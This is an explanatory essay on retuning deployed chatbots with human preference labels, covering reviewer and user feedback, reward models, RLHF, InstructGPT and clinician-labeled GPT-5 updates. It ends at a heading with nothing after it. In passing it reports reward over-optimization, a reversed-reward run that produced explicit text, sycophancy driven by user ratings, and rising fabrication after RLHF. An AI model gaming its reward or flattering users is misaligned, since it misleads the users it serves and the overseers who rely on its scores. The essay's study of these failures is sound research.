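# Retuning a deployed language model on human preference labels: methods, evidence and evaluation

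## How a deployed model is rated and retuned

Retuning means further training a deployed language model on data from its use. A company that runs a chatbot samples the prompts people send to it, collects human judgments of the answers, converts those judgments into training data and trains a new version. If the new version passes its tests, it replaces the old one, and the company uses its answers for the next round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full public account of this process at Meta, covering 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's target was engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat, so the paper's numbers are weak evidence about chatbots for factual questions, although the stages of the loop are much the same.

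Judgments come from reviewers, whom the company pays and instructs to judge answers, and from users, who ask the questions. A preference label is a recorded human judgment, either a score for one answer or a choice between two. A user reaction is anything a user does that suggests what they thought of an answer, whether or not they meant it as a judgment, such as giving a thumbs-up, sending an emoji, complaining, retrying or leaving.

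### One prompt and its log

Suppose a tenant types: "Write a short, firm email to my landlord, Mr Okafor. He has kept my deposit for six weeks. The flat is 14 Mill Lane." The chatbot writes a 350-word email that apologises twice and cites a law giving landlords 14 days to pay. The tenant presses thumbs-down and types "shorter, and stop apologising". The second email is 80 words long, with no apologies, and cites the same 14-day law. The tenant copies it and leaves. The company's servers now hold the prompt, both emails, the thumbs-down, the complaint and the time the tenant left.

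How the company may use that log depends on its terms and the user's settings. OpenAI may train on conversations from its consumer services unless the user opts out, but it excludes business and API customers by default (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic asks consumers to choose whether it may train on their chats, and it may separately use chats flagged for safety review to improve enforcement of its usage policy (*Is my data used for model training?*). Google's use depends on a setting called "Keep activity" (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*).

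The tenant probably thought of the thumb click as a complaint about one email, but under all three companies' terms it changes what the company may do with the user's chats. OpenAI may train on the entire rated conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, although it otherwise keeps the chats of users who decline training for 30 days. A Gemini user who sends feedback with "Keep activity" off also shares context that can include the last 24 hours of chats.

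People may read the conversation too. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read user content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It may also send selected portions to contractors for labeling. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Anthropic employees cannot open conversations by default, with exceptions for feedback and for enforcing the usage policy. For users who allow training, Anthropic restricts access to a small number of people involved in model training (*I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*).

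Google and Anthropic both detach chats from the user's account before such review, but Mr Okafor's name is in the text itself, so a separate step has to remove it. Meta uses rules and models to look for high-risk identifiers before any conversation reaches annotation or training. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in 2022 for BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot. Users agreed not to type personal information, and the researchers still scrubbed the conversations before crowdworkers saw them. Scrubbing doesn't hinder review in the tenant's case, since a reviewer can judge the email just as well with "[NAME]" in it. It makes some other answers hard to check, such as one about a particular town's bus timetable when the town's name has been removed.

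### Which answers get judged

Reviewers can't read every answer, so the company has to choose which ones they see. Nie and colleagues first discard near-duplicates, using a program that groups prompts by similarity of meaning. They then require that at least 10% of the sample be opening turns, because they consider first impressions important, and that no single AI character supply more than 3%. Without such limits, a few heavy users or popular topics can dominate the training data.

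Choosing which population to sample matters more. Only a random sample of traffic directly shows how often the model fails, but it requires a lot of reviewing. If 3% of answers are bad, reviewers must read a thousand to find about thirty.

Flagging reduces the work of finding failures. A rule, a classifier or a reward model (a model trained on preference labels to predict how highly people would rate an answer) picks out suspicious answers, and reviewers read only those. For one stage of training, Nie and colleagues choose prompts whose answers scored low or varied widely in score. Wide variation is useful because it means the model can already write a better answer some of the time. But flagging finds only the failures that the program can detect. A program that catches long, apologetic emails may miss an invented law. Answers selected for low scores will also tend to score higher when someone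 rates them again, even if the model is unchanged (regression to the mean).

Most users rate nothing, and those who do are disproportionately very pleased or, more often, annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites one deployed system that, judging by its ratings, gave good answers 34% of the time, when the corrected figure was 83%. These figures come from an earlier filing on the same method, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement. Such a gap can arise when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. For example, if 8,300 of 10,000 answers are good, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 9.5% of the 1,700 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, there will be 83 thumbs-up and about 161 thumbs-down. Only 34% of the ratings will then be positive.

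Correcting for this is hard because the same tally of thumbs can come from either a good model with irritable raters or a mediocre model with even-handed ones. In simulations on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality, Morandi and Viswanathan found that the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough outside knowledge of how often raters give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Without that knowledge, the corrected estimates were still off by 22 to 33 points.

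Ratings from volunteers may be more useful for comparing tasks than for measuring overall quality. *Working with AI* (2025), an analysis of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, uses separate samples of uniformly selected and rated conversations, and relies mostly on the uniform sample because of selection bias in the rated one. Yet across kinds of work, the share of thumbs-up correlated above 0.75 with the share of tasks that a language model judged complete. This offers only some reassurance, because the language model's judgments of completion agreed only weakly with people's.

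### What a label costs and what it tells

Thumbs ratings are the cheapest labels because the company pays nothing for them, and giving one takes the user a second. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024), 76% of 526 respondents had given thumbs feedback, 63% had given feedback after regenerating an answer, and 29% had written feedback. But a thumbs rating contains almost no detail. The tenant's thumbs-down could be a reaction to the answer's length, its apologies or its account of the law. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers.

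Silent reactions are even more plentiful and more ambiguous. The tenant left because the second email met their need, but on a companionship app, leaving at that point might count as a failure. Meta tried five user signals, including whether the user replied within ten minutes, and kept only that signal and the thumbs-up for selecting training examples.

A written complaint is much rarer and much more informative, because the user can specify what to change, as in "Shorter, and stop apologising". A person or program must still find such remarks in the logs and work out what they refer to, and the results so far are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides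 a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions that a model made with and without access to the feedback. The revisions made with access fixed the specific fault significantly more often, but a language model judging in place of a person frequently preferred the revision that had missed the fault. The grading method may therefore partly explain the disappointing results from using complaints.

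A company can ask its paid reviewers to score each answer or to choose between two. A reviewer might give the first email 3 out of 7. A score shows whether the reviewer thinks an answer is good enough, but one person's 3 is another's 5. Choosing between two answers avoids that problem because the reviewer only has to say which is better. Choices are also quick to collect in bulk, since ranking four answers settles six pairs and ranking nine settles 36. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this shortcut for OpenAI's early InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. However, a choice doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough. Both of the tenant's emails cite the doubtful law, so the reviewer will prefer an email that cites it whichever one they choose.

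The most demanding label to collect is a correction, where the reviewer rewrites the answer. It takes minutes instead of seconds and requires someone who can write a better answer than the model did. Meta asks for rewrites only of low-quality answers. It also has reviewers answer fixed questions about known faults, such as whether the model refused a harmless request or used a stock phrase.

Each of these labels records a judgment rather than an objective fact about the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, in which a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reviewer with a few minutes, no address and no knowledge of the country's tenancy law would struggle to catch the 14-day claim. The reviewer also has to guess what the tenant wanted, a limitation that Ouyang and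 colleagues acknowledged in their own data.

### From choices to a reward model

The tenant's conversation can now become training data in more than one form. If a reviewer rewrites the email without the law, the prompt and the rewrite become an example for the model to copy. If a reviewer prefers the short email to the long one, the two emails become a preference pair, two answers to the same prompt with one marked better. A thumbs-down alone is the least useful because it marks an answer to avoid without showing a better one. Engineers can still get some use from it by having the model write new answers to the same prompt and sending those to reviewers.

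Preference pairs need some cleaning, because if the preferred answer is nearly always the shorter one, training will mostly teach the model to be brief. Nie and colleagues therefore filter their pairs by criteria such as differences in length and emoji count.

The usual way to turn pairs into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a single number r, its reward, and predicts choices from the difference:

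P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the short email (A) has a reward of 2 and the long one (B) has a reward of 1, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 out of 100 judgments will favor the short email. Equal rewards would give 0.5. Because only differences matter, adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward model built from pairs has no natural point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

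A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered to output a number in place of text. Training adjusts it to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing this loss on each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the reviewer picks the short email, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the reviewer picks the long one. Picking the short email increases the difference between the two rewards, and picking the long one reduces it. The less expected choice has the larger effect, with a gradient of size 0.73 rather than 0.27. If 73 of 100 labels favored the short email and 27 favored the long one, these effects would balance and the difference would settle at 1.

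The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula makes strong assumptions. It treats the labels as draws from one population whose preferences follow a single scale. If a third email, C, has a reward of 0, the formula implies that the short email beats C 88% of the time, whatever people actually think of that comparison. The formula also produces the same reward whether everyone leans slightly towards short emails or 27% of people firmly want long ones.

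### Training the new version

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler method. It adjusts the model so that, given the tenant's prompt, each successive word of the corrected email becomes more probable. Over many thousands of examples, the model comes to write more like them. A model can also write the examples. In a procedure called rejection sampling, Meta's engineers have a model write several answers to a user's prompt, score them with the reward model, and keep the best one if its score clears a preset threshold.

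In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns from its own answers rather than from examples to copy. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Companies usually practise RLHF with a fixed prompt and a score for a single answer, so the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation counts only if the reward model happens to reflect it.

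A reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people judged. Pushed hard enough, training will find odd answers that score well and that nobody would like, which is over-optimization: the score goes on rising while the thing it stood for stops improving or falls. The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the old model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the objective in roughly this form:

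maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible answers, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily the new model is penalized for differing from the old one. In the ideal solution, the new model multiplies the old odds between two answers by e raised to the power (r(A) − r(B)) / β. Suppose the old model wrote twenty long emails for every short one, and these were the only two possible answers. With the reward difference of 1 from before, β = 1 raises the share of short emails from about 5% to 12%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 99.9%. A small β thus makes the model almost always give the answer that only 73% of judges prefer, and it amplifies any mistake in the reward model in the same way.

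In the early 2020s, the whole procedure consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model and one run of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, with extensive reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check and, in some cases, a final step that merges several specialised models into one. Preference labels matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as the tone of an email to a landlord.

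### Tests before release

The candidate model first answers held-out prompts, which the engineers kept out of training. Reviewers compare its answers with the old model's, and the share of comparisons it wins is its win rate. When a reviewer chats with both models at once, Nie and colleagues pick at random which model's answer continues the conversation, so that neither model controls its direction. They also run standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding to check whether retuning has damaged any abilities, and count such things as false refusals and emoji. OpenAI described a similar sequence in 2025 that also included what its staff call "vibe checks", in which experienced employees talk to the model.

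The last step is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new model and compares what they do. Meta typically gives each version 10% of traffic and measures the results over one week. It reports the change in engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and in engagement depth, the amount of use among those who used the product at all. A model that drives away its most casual users can raise the average depth among those who stay, which is a reason to read the two figures together. If the results satisfy the company, it releases the new model to everyone, and later user feedback concerns that model's responses.

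### Whose judgment should count

The tenant was content with the second email. A reviewer would probably have preferred it too. Neither of them checked the law.

One view holds that trained reviewers should drive the retuning, because a company can select them, instruct them and audit their work. Meta's engineers take this view. Their main reward comes from reviewers' choices, and they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. A second view favors users' own reactions, because only the user knows what the response was for, as when a tenant asks for help with an email. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, which correlate with users returning over the long term, but cautions that this score alone would over-weight positive tone. A third view holds that no one's preference should be the goal. Preference labels are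 then treated as evidence about quality, sometimes good evidence, that should not override a factual check, such as whether a 14-day law cited in the tenant's email exists.

These views differ on whether bad answers can become good training data. Reviewers can rewrite a bad answer and users can say what was wrong with it, but if neither notices the false law, the model will learn it from the improved email. The views also differ on whether gains last over repeated rounds. The judges in each round rate answers shaped by the previous one, and fresh labels might correct the accumulated errors or add to them. Finally, the views differ on what a higher win rate shows. Someone who trusts the judges will see it as close to a definition of a better model, while a sceptic will want to know what the judges were able to check.

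## The case for labels from trained reviewers

The tenant had little reason to check the 14-day law, since the email looked right and the deposit was overdue. A reviewer could have checked it, if the company had asked for that and paid for the time. Much of the case for reviewers is that a company can control the quality of their work in ways it can't with users. It can test reviewers before it hires them, give them written standards, have a second person inspect their work and drop those who do it badly.

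A company also decides what reviewers read. Users rate few answers, and for mixed reasons, but reviewers can read a sample of all requests, including those from people who never rate an answer. Users are also poor judges of the answers to some prompts. For example, someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may well like an answer that agrees.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for reviewers: extending the designers' judgment to more answers than the designers could read, supplying independent evidence about which answers are good, and holding authority to decide. The first role is the easiest to defend, because the reviewers are applying the designers' standard and nobody has to show that they are typical of users. But their labels must match that standard, which they failed to do in an early attempt at OpenAI.

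### Copied summaries in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on choices by workers from the labeling company Scale AI. Each worker read a text and picked the best of four possible outputs. In two of the tasks, which were about style, workers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage of fiction. About 5,000 choices per task were enough to train a model whose continuations workers preferred to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness.

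The other tasks were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 choices for each main model. Workers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit. Despite these win rates, the model was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Workers slightly preferred an even cruder method, which used the first three sentences of the text as the summary.

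Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from the model that copied, and found 29 and 26 of them accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 19 and 8. The instructions told workers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so the workers' choices partly reflected what they had been told to look for. But this doesn't explain why they rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that workers wanted to finish quickly and could work very fast by selecting whichever summary copied.

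The agreement rates fit that explanation. With four options, random picks would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two workers 46%, and a researcher and a worker 38%. The workers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, whose standard they were supposed to apply, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut. On happy continuations, where there was nothing to copy, a researcher and a worker agreed 44% of the time and two workers 38%. These estimates come from only 100 questions per task, so the differences are suggestive at best.

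Supervision was also weak. Workers labeled the model's latest outputs while it trained, and each label arrived roughly 30 minutes after the sample was produced. The team often didn't notice a fall in label quality until the training run had ended. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that workers had been instructed to rate lowest. The researchers later noted that letting any worker halt training could have prevented this.

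Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it, because a high score shows only that the model has learned to match their choices. They planned to collect labels in batches instead, which would leave time for inspection.

OpenAI's later summarization projects kept the reviewers and supervised them more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on choices between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, and about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of that gain may be deference, but it suggests that many disagreements arise because someone missed something in the text rather than because tastes differ. For *Recursively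 Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeler often gave detailed comments on the first labeler's work, and the first could reply.

### InstructGPT and its reviewers

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the requests customers made. The prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. Each time users switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert told them that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The researchers left out data from customers who were running the models in their own products.

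They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also split the data by user, so that no user's prompts were in both the training and test sets. If they had split it by prompt, near-identical requests from one customer could have ended up in both sets, and the test would have partly measured how well the model remembered its training data.

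Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. They screened candidates by comparing their labels for sensitive texts and rankings of answers with the researchers' own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. During the project, the researchers answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats this as a clear case of reviewers extending the designers' judgment. The researchers likewise wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

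The contractors' work fed the first two of three training stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | reviewers 11,295; customers 1,430 | wrote model answers |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | reviewers 6,623; customers 26,584 | ranked four to nine answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | customers only | nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

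The first stage drew much less on real use than the phrase "customer prompts" suggests, because reviewers supplied nearly nine in ten of its prompts. Many of those were variants of one instruction with different examples.

Any two reviewers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every comparison were equally contested, that rate would mean reviewers split about 84 to 16 on each one. Since the team usually paid for only one label per comparison, about one label in six would then record the minority view, and the data would not show which ones.

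### What the reviewers preferred

In the test, reviewers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. Both models had the same design and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Plain GPT-3 was easy to beat because it had learned only to continue text and often failed to treat a prompt as an instruction. Few-shot GPT-3, which received a short prefix showing it how to respond, was a fairer comparison. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best prefix. Reviewers still preferred InstructGPT to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time.

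The reviewers also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For these requests, then, a modest amount of human labeling helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. The retuning also took little computation. The final version of the large InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

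To test whether any training on instructions would have had this effect, the researchers tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast existing language-processing tasks as instructions. Reviewers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this mainly to a mismatch of tasks. Public collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classifying a text or answering a set question. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

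This comparison is good evidence for using real prompts but weaker evidence for using reviewers, because InstructGPT had both. Comparing InstructGPT with a model that had only gone through the first stage of training, where it learned to copy the reviewers' written answers, is a better test of their rankings. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time, so learning from rankings added a good deal to learning from examples.

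### What a preference for the whole answer can hide

The researchers also asked reviewers specific questions about each answer, including whether it made anything up. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is one of the best-known results in favor of reviewers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives a slightly different figure for InstructGPT and also includes the intermediate model, which was trained only to copy reviewers' written answers. It reports rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the intermediate model and 17% for InstructGPT. The second round of human input therefore made the model more popular but also about doubled how often it made up information.

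The reviewers could evidently spot made-up information, since these figures come from their own answers. The fault more likely lay in their instructions. While they labeled the training data, they were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order for the final tests. Reviewers could then favor a less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not in a high-stakes area such as therapy or legal advice. A reviewer following the later instructions would have had much more reason to look up the tenant's 14-day law than one following the earlier instructions.

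Advocates of trained reviewers find this kind of failure encouraging because a company can rewrite an instruction and train on the specific question as well as the overall preference. But the effects of an instruction can be hard to foresee. The InstructGPT researchers told reviewers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately.

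Results on other measures were mixed. In the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that its automatic scoring overstated the gain, and the conference version says only "more often". InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive language InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions of either kind. Two tests of social bias, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that differ only in the person they describe, showed no significant improvement.

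Reinforcement learning also damaged some of GPT-3's existing abilities. Scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and on translation from French to English. To limit the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model, old model) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

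Pretraining text is the ordinary writing from which GPT-3 first learned. The new term rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well, and γ sets the term's weight. The team used eight pretraining examples for every answer that the reward model scored. This reduced the drops in score on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, although reading comprehension and translation scores stayed somewhat below. Raising β, the penalty for drifting from the old model, worked worse. It lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

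The pretraining mix made little difference to which model the reviewers preferred. They were comparing answers to customers' requests, few of which used the damaged abilities, so their preferences barely reflected the damage. Even when reviewers are careful, abilities missing from the sample they review need separate tests.

### Clinicians and ChatGPT

OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. For some subjects, a company has to hire people with that expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described how clinicians helped retune GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, for conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

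The argument for using reviewers rather than users is strongest for conversations with people in a crisis, who may reward the wrong answer or be unable to rate anything. These conversations are also very rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. The company therefore has to search for these cases and decide in advance what a good answer looks like, and it wrote detailed guides for this purpose.

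More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated answers from different models, and others analysed responses or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to hard cases. OpenAI published the results of that review alongside scores from automated graders and estimates from real traffic.

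| Subject | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, GPT-4o to new GPT-5 | Automated graders: compliant answers, August to October GPT-5 | Real traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant answers since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

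All the figures in the table show an improvement, but they support one another less than they appear to. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Some of the improvement that the clinicians saw may therefore have come before the October update. OpenAI also gives the clinicians' results as relative reductions, without the underlying rates, so a 39% fall could mean that undesired answers went from 60% to 37%, or from 10% to 6%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer.

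According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were built around cases that existing models handled badly, so some of the rise in the automated scores may be regression to the mean. The addendum also reports a small loss on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. The clinicians' labels didn't necessarily cause this loss, since the update may have included other changes.

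When two clinicians judged whether the same answer was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair, but how good it is depends on the share of answers the clinicians found undesirable, which the company doesn't report. If they found half undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and 74%, the midpoint of the range, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If they found only a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68%, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way.

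Other researchers have found much worse agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists calibrated on a shared scoring guide rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means raters score every answer identically and a value near 0 means one rater's scores barely predict another's. Researchers commonly treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Each had a coherent clinical philosophy, but they differed on how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. Averaging their scores would train a model towards a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse.

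Narrower questions seem to help reviewers agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among human raters who applied specific criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, to answers for users with symptoms of psychosis. The paper lists using domain experts as raters as a next step, so the agreement came from people following experts' criteria rather than from experts using their own judgment. This is a good result for a company that wants reviewers to apply an existing standard to new answers. It doesn't show whether the standard is right, and the three psychiatrists' disagreement suggests that a different panel might have written a different one.

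### Whom the reviewers represent

One objection is that a few dozen contractors can't represent the people who use a model. Of the roughly 40 who worked on InstructGPT, 19 answered a demographic survey. Of those 19, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

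Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the reviewers were only one of several groups whose preferences shaped the model. The researchers wrote the reviewers' instructions, and customers chose the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards those employees' networks. A customer could also want something that its users didn't, such as a model that keeps them on a platform for as long as possible.

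Anthropic recruited differently at about the same time. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, the company's 2022 reviewers were all based in the United States, 68% of them were White, and Anthropic didn't filter them by how often they agreed with anyone. Anthropic describes the arrangement for its Claude 3 and Claude 4 models only in general terms, saying that data work platforms engage people who choose between answers, rate them and look for weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that because companies keep this work private, outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves as the reviewers' instructions said it should.

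The choice of reviewers can change the labels considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing preference data. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing random noise should have left most averages about where they were, but the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction. A company that screens reviewers for consistency therefore also shifts the verdict.

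Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that many ratings aren't preferences, because people asked for an opinion often make one up on the spot. This objection is most damaging if reviewers are supposed to represent the public. A trained reviewer, like an examiner using a marking scheme, needs to understand the criteria but doesn't need a personal preference. But a company that defends its reviewers this way concedes that the values in the labels are largely its own, so it has to defend those values instead of pointing to the people it hired.

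To answer part of the objection, the InstructGPT team hired a second group of reviewers who produced no training data and hadn't gone through the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original reviewers. The team also split the original reviewers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by reviewers in the left-out groups, compared with 72.4% for reviewers whose labels were used in training.

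So InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, which was a serious possibility after the copied summaries of 2019. Screening also seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since the unscreened reviewers agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%) than the screened ones. But the unscreened reviewers came from the same two suppliers and were also paid to judge other people's requests without knowing what those people needed. This test wouldn't detect habits that come from the job itself, such as rewarding an answer that looks thorough. The researchers had earlier stopped asking reviewers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because reviewers had to guess too much about how someone would use it. The customers who wrote the prompts could often have said, but the study didn't include their ratings.

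## The case for learning from users' own reactions

Advocates of learning from user reactions think the main fault of relying on reviewers is that it leaves out users' own verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by a team at Meta, argues that reviewers supply "proxy preferences defined by researchers" and are a poor substitute for users once a product serves a huge and varied public.

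The central argument for learning from users' reactions is that only the user knows what the answer was for. The revision experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimates how much that knowledge adds. On real conversations, the stronger of their two models addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% of the time when it wasn't. For the weaker model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These are rough estimates, because the program that scored the revisions agreed only weakly with people on real conversations. It agreed well with people on errors the researchers had planted, where feedback raised the stronger model's success from 86% to 96% and the weaker model's from 43% to 78%. A strong model can therefore guess most faults without seeing the complaint, but the complaint helps with the rest.

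Reactions are also cheap, and they come from the tasks people bring to the product. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, point out that the supply of reactions grows with use rather than with the labeling budget. They had a language model classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, and after the fifth turn of a conversation the share was 83%. They also measured how varied the requests were by the average distance in meaning between them. WildChat scored highest at 0.865, but HelpSteer2, a newer reviewer dataset, came close at 0.848. An older one from Anthropic scored 0.751.

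Some of what only the user knows is of little use to anyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this complaint would give vegan recipes to everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to sort the negative feedback in their logs, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question. Users' tastes also conflict. Jin and colleagues found that among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer expansive answers and 36% concise ones, so a single model retuned on everyone's reactions will still disappoint many of the people who reacted.

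### Love reactions at Meta

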